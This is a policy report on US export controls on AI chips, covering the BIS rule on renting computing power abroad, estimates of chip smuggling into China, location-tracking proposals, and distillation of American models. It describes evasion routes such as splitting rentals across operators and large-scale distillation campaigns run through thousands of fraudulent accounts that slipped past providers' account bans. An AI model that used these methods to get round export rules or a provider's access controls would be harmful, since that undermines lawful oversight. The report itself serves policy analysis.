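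Suppose a company wants to sell Nvidia servers to a data center in Japan. It must first find out how much computing power the data center provides, or will provide, to companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. If the amount is above a threshold, the seller needs a license. Computing power provided to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places also counts, so a Chinese group can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

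BIS expects the seller to obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, and to be able to produce that information later. A simple assurance from the data center isn't enough. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to The National Law Review.

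This ownership question is wider than the license requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight says BIS may be stretching the term "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. The passage on ownership gives no percentage like the 25 percent that banks use, so an operator will find it hard to tell how much a minority Chinese stake in a Japanese start-up matters.

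If the data center operator refuses to answer or can't, BIS treats this as a red flag. Unless the seller resolves it before shipping, BIS presumes the seller knew the chips would be put to a prohibited use. Under export law, "knowledge" already includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, but the presumption goes further because the seller can no longer benefit from its customer's silence. American chips are hard to replace, so most operators will probably answer.

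The license requirement also covers computing power provided "for" a restricted company. For example, a Malaysian firm with no Chinese owners could rent the chips and train a model for a Chinese developer. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that the requirement covers such a customer if the exporter has reason to know about the arrangement. The seller therefore has to ask who the data center's customers are, and the data center's operator has to ask whom those customers are working for.

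These duties continue after the sale. A seller that ships without a license must tell the data center operator that renting to restricted companies above the threshold will require a license from BIS, according to another article in The National Law Review (2026). If the operator later takes on such customers, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a license even though the chips have not moved, and even if it had no part in importing them. No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

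### Existing operators, recommendation systems and five more countries

Data centers that already provided significant computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these operators would be breaking. In practice, they could lose their supply of new chips, which will worry an operator much more if it plans to expand than if it already has all the chips it wants.

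BIS made an exception for recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. A data center qualifies only if the restricted companies it serves use its computing power exclusively for such systems, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

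However, a recommendation system can run on the same chips as a language model, so a customer could switch from one to the other without new hardware. The operator has to either trust the customer or monitor what it runs. Customers have good reason to object to monitoring, since it could expose their data and trade secrets.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips, for any use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need a license, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, any further users, and the type and number of chips. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

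### What 12 million TPP means in chips

The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips that a data center makes available to restricted companies. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold, which would fill about 95 eight-chip servers. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the cluster would use roughly one megawatt, far less than a modern AI data center.

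It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 223 of its B300 chips would reach it. If BIS keeps the threshold fixed, smaller orders will exceed it as chips improve. This is why Egan and Heim wanted the government to keep adjusting it.

The table applies the threshold to some of the cases from Chinese procurement records. The PLA laboratory asked to buy its 16 H100s, so the first row shows what would have happened if it had rented them from a data center abroad. The second row assumes that the Paratera contract was for H100s. The last row covers a rental about the size of one reported Chinese rental of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

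| Rented chips | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (PLA laboratory) | 15,832 | 253,312 | 2% |
| 230 H100s (Paratera contract) | 15,832 | 3,641,360 | 30% |
| 758 H100s | 15,832 | 12,000,656 | just over 100% |
| 2,300 B200s | 36,000 | 82,800,000 | 690% |

The laboratory could have rented 47 times as many H100s without reaching the threshold on its own. The rule is therefore aimed at companies that develop large models. BIS's summary gives the rule's purpose as making it harder for companies in restricted countries to train advanced models on American chips. Of the two ways American chips help the PLA, the rule mainly affects the PLA's adoption of models from civilian companies, and it does little about military laboratories that rent one or two servers.

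The total may also include what other customers rent, though. Most law firms' summaries refer to "companies" in the plural, which suggests that an operator must add up what all its Chinese customers rent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead describes the limit as applying to a single company. If the plural reading is right, a PLA laboratory that rents from an operator with a large Chinese developer among its customers would come under the same license, so the laboratory would do better to rent from an operator with hardly any other Chinese customers.

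Even model developers can do some training below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 757 H100s. V3 was one of the best open-weight models of its time, but it was two years old by the end of 2026. The leading American training runs use more than 100 times as many chips as a tenant could rent below the threshold.

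WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a license. But a lower threshold means more operators have to ask more customers about their owners. To catch the PLA laboratory's 16 H100s, BIS would have to set the threshold at about 250,000 TPP, which would extend the checks to many ordinary companies that rent two or three servers.

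### Did a 2023 rule already cover renting?

BIS also says much of this was already illegal. Its 2023 control on exports to third countries requires a license for chips sent "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Most companies took this to mean they could not sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS says the control also always applied when a Chinese company was directly or indirectly the purchaser, or when it was the data center's only or main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the control to report themselves.

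The two tests catch different data centers. A data center with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to a single Chinese company is far below 12 million TPP. On BIS's reading, though, the sale of those chips needed a license if the seller knew about the plan, because the control has no minimum size. A data center with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and pass the older test, although this would be about 65 times the new threshold. Mint, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has told customers it will not sell to any that rent more than 50 percent of their chips to Chinese companies. A seller that relied on this limit alone would miss the larger data center. A small Chinese tenant in a large data center with few other Chinese customers passes both tests.

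BIS's account of the past is hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. It said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more legal authority. Mike Lawler, who introduced the bill, told the House that existing law did not apply to remote access.

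BIS had another chance to clear this up in May 2026, but its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) did not mention renting. The guidance confirmed that the 2023 control still applied to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, and added that legitimate data center operators could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

BIS's best argument is that the word "for" is broader than "to" and can plausibly include chips that a seller ships to one company for another's benefit. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the control had existed for years without anyone noticing it. A company that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2024 could reasonably have believed this was legal.

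BIS has a stronger legal case for regulating new chip sales than for regulating a foreign operator whose chips arrived years ago and have not moved. For new sales, the license requirement applies to the export of a chip and depends on what the buyer will do with it, and BIS has long used controls of this kind. Regulating the foreign operator comes close to licensing the service itself. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether the law allows every part of the rule. If Congress passes the remote-access provisions, this doubt should largely disappear for future rentals, but companies' liability for past ones would remain in dispute.

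### What the checks miss

The largest gap is for small military users. Under the new rule, an operator can rent out a server with eight H200s without a license, even if it knows the customer is a Chinese university with military ties.

Customers can also hide who they are. An operator must rely mostly on company registers and what its customers tell it, and a Chinese buyer can ask a foreign partner to sign the contract. Military buyers already work through intermediaries inside China, including the one-person firms that WireScreen found. An operator may also correctly identify a Chinese software company as its customer without learning that the company is working for the PLA.

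BIS anticipated that tenants would split their workloads, so it counts data centers as one if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if they are only linked digitally. But a customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, none of which would know about the other rentals.

Those 7,000 chips would be more useful for running a finished model than for training a new one. In training, the chips usually have to exchange results every few seconds, so spreading a run over distant sites makes it slower and more complicated. When developers run a finished model, each server can answer questions independently, so ten separate sites are nearly as good as one. The threshold is therefore better at preventing large training runs than at limiting how widely a Chinese company can deploy a model. The PLA would still have reason to avoid running secret systems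 on foreign servers, because the operator might inspect the data or cut off access in a crisis.

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese developer may therefore need no license under this rule to rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Malaysia. American companies must still follow the rule in their foreign data centers, because it depends on where the chips are. The rule proposed in 2024 would have required identity checks for foreign customers of data centers in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could also cover these data centers, since its definition has no exception for chips in the United States.

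Customer checks largely cannot reach rentals within China. If Northwestern Polytechnical's rented servers were in China, the operator had no reason to answer an American seller's questions, particularly if it had bought the chips from smugglers. BIS has some influence only over chips it has licensed. Its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants to submit a list of remote users in China and seven other countries. But Beijing has let in few of these chips, and American officials would find it hard to verify the list inside China.

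Finally, a Chinese company can rent Chinese chips. The rule gives BIS no practical way to inspect a Chinese data center full of Huawei processors. A refusal by a foreign data center matters less as Huawei becomes able to supply more of these processors.

### What the checks provide

Before the rule, a seller could ship chips to a data center in Malaysia without asking who would use them, and the US government might not find out. Now the seller has to collect information about the data center operator's customers. Operators that want to keep serving large Chinese customers have to apply for licenses by February, and the applications should give BIS its first systematic information about who rents what computing power. The monthly reports on the five countries will show where American-owned companies are sending chips.

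Sellers must be able to produce information about an operator's checks, but for most sales they don't have to submit it, so BIS will not see everything they collect. The information becomes useful when an investigator already suspects something and asks for it, as is often the case with bank records. Even then, someone has to act on it. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of smuggling, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List only in November 2026.

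Licensing also lets the government choose among customers. BIS could allow a Chinese carmaker to rent chips for designing vehicles but refuse a developer that sells to the PLA. It could also approve a limited amount of computing power and reconsider a year later. A complete ban would be simpler to enforce, but foreign data centers would lose harmless customers along with dangerous ones and have more reason to look for chips outside American control.

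To choose well, BIS has to know which Chinese companies work for the military, and it cannot rely on the companies' own answers. Chinese procurement records name hundreds of the PLA's suppliers. By comparing those names with the customer lists of foreign data centers, investigators could find a military supplier that rents only a few servers, far below the threshold. The rule does not require operators to hand over lists of small customers, so BIS would have to ask for them.

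## How much computing power gets around the controls

Chinese companies have two main ways to get American chips they are not allowed to buy. They can get chips that were smuggled into China, or rent chips from data centers in other countries. The best public estimates suggest that by the end of 2025 these two routes supplied about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. The true share could be much lower or higher, because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies don't publish theirs.

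### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It starts with a dozen cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and news investigations, and excludes attempts known to have failed. The smallest case involved a college student with six A100s. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that.

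This total could be too high, since courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be far too low, because it includes only detected smuggling. Epoch AI therefore reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected cases.

To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, the researchers had to guess what share comes to light. They chose 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. They expect a higher detection rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because a smuggler who is caught once often leaves records of earlier shipments.

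The detection rate affects the result more than any other assumption. Epoch AI's median estimate from the ledger is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of 25 percent, this implies that roughly 130,000 of the H100-equivalents in the ledger reached China. The same 130,000 would imply a total of about 165,000 if investigators and reporters had found 80 percent of all smuggling, and 1.3 million if they had found 10 percent.

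As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from sales inside China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers and The New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The middle of those ranges is about 75 dealers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year, but a few very large dealers could raise the total considerably.

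The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

### What has happened to Supermicro and Megaspeed

Supermicro is an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, a sales manager and the outside contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the alleged scheme began around October 2023, and Sun helped set up dummy servers for a US inspector to find.

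Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that smugglers diverted between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the indictment gives a value for only some of them, $510 million worth in April and May 2025. If only those reached China, the total would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

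Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that his sentencing is set for September 2027 and that the sales manager has not yet appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that the trial has moved to March 2027. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which announced in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme.

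The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 were mostly Blackwells, so Epoch AI counted them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They could be in China, or in data centers that Nvidia did not list. Epoch AI's model let the number that reached China range from zero to all 50,000.

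Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. US authorities had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026. A week later, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred.

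Megaspeed says it obeys US export law, and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent hardware out of the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says there is no evidence that it did. The law firm's count could substantially change Epoch AI's total, which falls from 282,000 to 171,000 without Megaspeed.

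In a smaller case, Singapore has charged five people and six companies, including Aperia, which sold servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say two of the other companies bought 917 servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025, despite having reason to believe the servers were linked to a crime. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

### Other estimates and the customs records

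The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Going by the stock sellers claimed to have, around 100,000 H100s were for sale, though CNAS considered the sellers' figures patchy and probably unreliable.

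ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to the CNAS figure, for a total of 452,000, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Supermicro indictment alone raised the 2025 estimate by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for dealers and their sales, so an error by CNAS would affect all three. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

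Customs records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a September 2026 comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of these servers may not have contained AI chips. Still, a gap this large makes it less likely that smuggling was much below Epoch AI's lower bound.

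### Renting chips in other countries

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in data centers abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is its largest estimate for any source. ChinaTalk added up ranges for known projects, used tenders and press reports to estimate rentals from American, European and other Asian data centers, and then applied a multiplier to account for unreported rentals.

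The rental estimate depends most on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance also has an arrangement with a company called Aolani Cloud. ChinaTalk also includes ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia. The chip count is better known for INF Tech, a Chinese company that rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips, equivalent to some 5,200 H100s. That is only half a percent of the rental estimate, so most of the estimate depends on arrangements about which much less is public.

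Cloud rental is the least certain part of ChinaTalk's account. Nvidia and Huawei report sales, and some smuggling cases reach court, but cloud companies don't have to publish their customers' nationality. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. It knows even less about "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

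ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is not very convincing, because a developer can rent a single large cluster and train inside one data center. The delay is a problem for a run spread over many small rentals, but it hardly matters between engineers in Shanghai and a cluster in Johor.

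Tencent's reaction to the rule that now restricts rental also suggests that Chinese companies were training abroad. Two days after BIS released the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Lau expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. Alibaba said it was still assessing the rule's effects, which could include changes to some of its plans for data centers abroad.

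Lau may have had reasons to exaggerate, such as excusing a late model, but executives don't usually volunteer bad news to investors. It is too early to know how much rental will fall, since BIS may still license some existing operators. New projects will be an early test. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* describes a data center due to open in Malaysia in 2027, with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers, mainly for a large Chinese technology company. A project of that size would be far above the rule's threshold.

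Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rental could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If licenses are hard to get, some of this demand will probably move to smugglers. That happened when Nvidia's H20 was banned from April to July 2025. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in those months.

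### China's computing power by source

ChinaTalk's full account covers chips bought legally, smuggled, made in China and rented abroad. The ranges are its 90 percent intervals.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
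| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The world total was roughly 20 million, so Chinese companies had access to about 14 percent of it.

Counting in H100-equivalents distorts some of these figures. H20s made up nearly half of the legal purchases by this measure. The H20 performs far fewer calculations per second than an H100, but its memory is fast, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better for running a finished model. China's capacity to run models is therefore larger than the table suggests. The figure for Chinese chips may be too high, because no outsiders have thoroughly tested whether the chips perform as advertised. It also includes Huawei chips whose processors came from Taiwan through a front company, which some would count as another way around the controls.

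A second ChinaTalk article used demand to estimate how many AI chips China has. It estimated that running China's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and other AI products keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. Chips that serve users are sometimes idle, so the article assumed 55 percent use, which raises the number needed to 431,000. Training would take about 128,000 more, for a minimum of roughly 558,000. The author then guessed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are working at a given moment, which puts the total acquired at 2.8 million.

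The agreement is weak evidence, even though the author had not seen the other article's result, because the total depends heavily on the 20 percent figure. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

### A bad leak or a large shortage?

More than half of the total in the table came from smuggled and rented chips, which supports the view that the controls leak badly. Without those chips, Chinese companies would have had about 1.36 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million. Smuggling and renting also gave them access to some of the best chips, including Blackwells, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. By ChinaTalk's figures, smugglers brought in about as much computing power as Chinese companies had bought legally.

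But China is still far behind. The rest of the world had about six times as much computing power as Chinese companies could use, including what they rented. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median raises China's share of the world total only from 14 to 15 percent, and using Epoch AI's upper bound of 1.6 million raises it to 20 percent. Only a much higher rental figure would overturn the conclusion. If Chinese companies really rented 9 million H100-equivalents, they would have had access to more than half of the world's AI computing power. That is hard to believe, because American cloud companies held about 16 million and also had to supply American developers and everyone else.

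The world total is also growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in one family of chips, Google's TPUs, which is three times Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled into China through 2025. To keep China's share from falling, smugglers and foreign data centers would have to increase their supply at the same pace.

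The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that if the United States had banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and stopped all smuggling, it would have gained 31 times as much new computing power that year as China. The actual ratio must have been lower, since smuggling continued.

Smuggled chips are also worth less to their buyers than the same chips in an American data center. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Many dealers sell a few dozen or a few hundred at a time, which is enough to run models but not to train the largest ones. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, although Chinese repair shops can do some of the work.

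The controls leak badly, but China is still short of chips. The shortage matters most to companies that want to train the largest models or serve hundreds of millions of users. The leaks matter more for the PLA's smaller uses. The demand-side article guesses that surveillance, military-related and industrial systems together use the full capacity of about 45,000 H100-equivalents, although its author trusts this figure least. At 55 percent utilization, these systems would need about 82,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the smuggled total on either estimate. If the Chinese government gave them priority, smuggled chips alone could supply them all.

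### Checking where chips are

When the US government licenses chips for a data center in Malaysia, it currently has to send someone to check whether the chips are still there. One alternative is for a trusted server to send each chip a message and time the reply, which shows roughly how far away the chip could be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China, since networks get congested, and an unplugged chip can't reply at all, so someone would still have to investigate in both cases.

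Nvidia already has software that can help with this, called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia, so customers can show US inspectors which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' data centers after delivery.

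The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia has not set a deadline, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that the company has not disclosed what will happen to customers that refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese developer can use a chip while it stays in the approved building in Malaysia, so location checks can't replace customer checks.

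Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Like the AI Overwatch Act, it is due to go into the annual defense bill, which Congress had not passed by early December.

The chip industry has fought the proposal. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. A few weeks later it decided to impose location checks on its customers, which makes Foster's account more plausible.

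The bill may still achieve little if the Commerce Department chooses a weak method. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version that a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to introduce the requirement and allowed "periodic" inspections instead of electronic tracking. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, argues that inspections should come at random or with very little notice, as nuclear inspections do, so that companies can't prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case support her argument.

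Even a strict version of the requirement would do little about chips already in China, since it applies to new exports and transfers. Those chips will lose value as newer ones appear, but they can keep running models for years.

### Enforcing the rules that exist

BIS could also hire more agents and inspectors. Tracking would add to their work, because they would have to follow up on every chip that doesn't reply or sends a suspicious reply, often with a foreign government's help. The Justice and Commerce departments said in November that they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. If Epoch AI is right that about three-quarters of smuggling goes undetected, additional investigators would have many more cases to find.

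More staff would not have solved every problem, however, because the administration sometimes chose not to act on what investigators had found. The Commerce Department had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 but put it on the Entity List only after the case became a public scandal and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about the delay. It had added no other company to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had already flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

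## Restricting access to the AI models themselves

Anyone who uses a trained model benefits from the computing power someone else used to train it. Restricting chips therefore achieves less if Chinese users can access American models over the internet, train their own models on those models' answers, or download a good model for free.

### Who may use an American model

American companies mostly decide for themselves who may use their models, and they set those limits in their terms of service. Washington's 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an exception. As of June 2026, export controls did not cover the unauthorized, large-scale copying of a model's answers (Osmonbekov, 2026).

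OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. For national security reasons, Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Both companies also restrict customers from using the models' answers to train competing models. Cheung (2026) notes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that OpenAI forbids national security and intelligence uses without its approval. These terms may be hard to enforce in court. Cheung cites a scholar at Xiangtan University who considers the bans on copying practically unenforceable because copyright protects the wording of an answer, not the ability that a copied model acquires.

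In practice, the companies rely on monitoring their own traffic and closing accounts. Anthropic looks for patterns that suggest organized copying and shares what it finds with other developers and the authorities. It has also tightened identity checks for schools, security researchers and start-ups. But new accounts replace closed ones within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Vetting customers is also harder for a model company than for a data center, where only a few customers rent hundreds of chips. A model company has far more customers to check, and any of them may be asking questions on someone else's behalf.

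### How a weaker model learns from a stronger one

In the original version of distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns to match the probabilities a stronger one (the teacher) gives to each possible next word. Companies with closed models don't reveal enough information for this. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the American open-weight model Olmo, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that developers now usually collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them.

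Training a student model on a teacher model's worked solutions saves computing power because the teacher's developer has already found good answers. To teach a model to solve hard problems by reinforcement learning, a developer has it try each problem many times and rewards the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing power goes into failed attempts, many of which the student can avoid by learning from the teacher's solutions.

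NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example of distillation from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If each example was 5,000 tokens long, they trained the model on about 54 million tokens. Alibaba had already trained it on about 18 trillion, more than 300,000 times as many. The distillation took little computation because it added a skill to a model that had already learned language and general knowledge, which took far more computation. Chinese developers still need their own chips for that earlier training.

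A student can learn what appears in the answers, such as how to work through a math problem or the order in which a programmer uses tools. It does not receive the teacher's weights, and it learns little about abilities the questions didn't require. The teacher's safety limits may not carry over either. The results are also unpredictable. Lambert writes that a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse, and that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. A student can also overtake its teacher. Lambert believes distillation from Anthropic's larger Opus model helped the company's Sonnet model do so.

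Distillation is a way for a Chinese company that has money but not enough chips to buy computing power. Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million tokens of output (Fortune, 2026), so 100 billion tokens would cost $5 million. A single rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs $4 million to $6 million, according to *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026). A company that buys the model's output also doesn't have to smuggle a rack into China or find electricity for it.

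### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Euronext reports that in June Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes the skills these operators sought.

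| Accused company | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating software tools |
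| Alibaba (linked operators) | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, multi-step reasoning |

The four cases differ too much in scale to be treated alike. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges a small experiment with a negligible effect on its next model. He estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which could noticeably improve a model. The comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so no account would have stood out by its volume.

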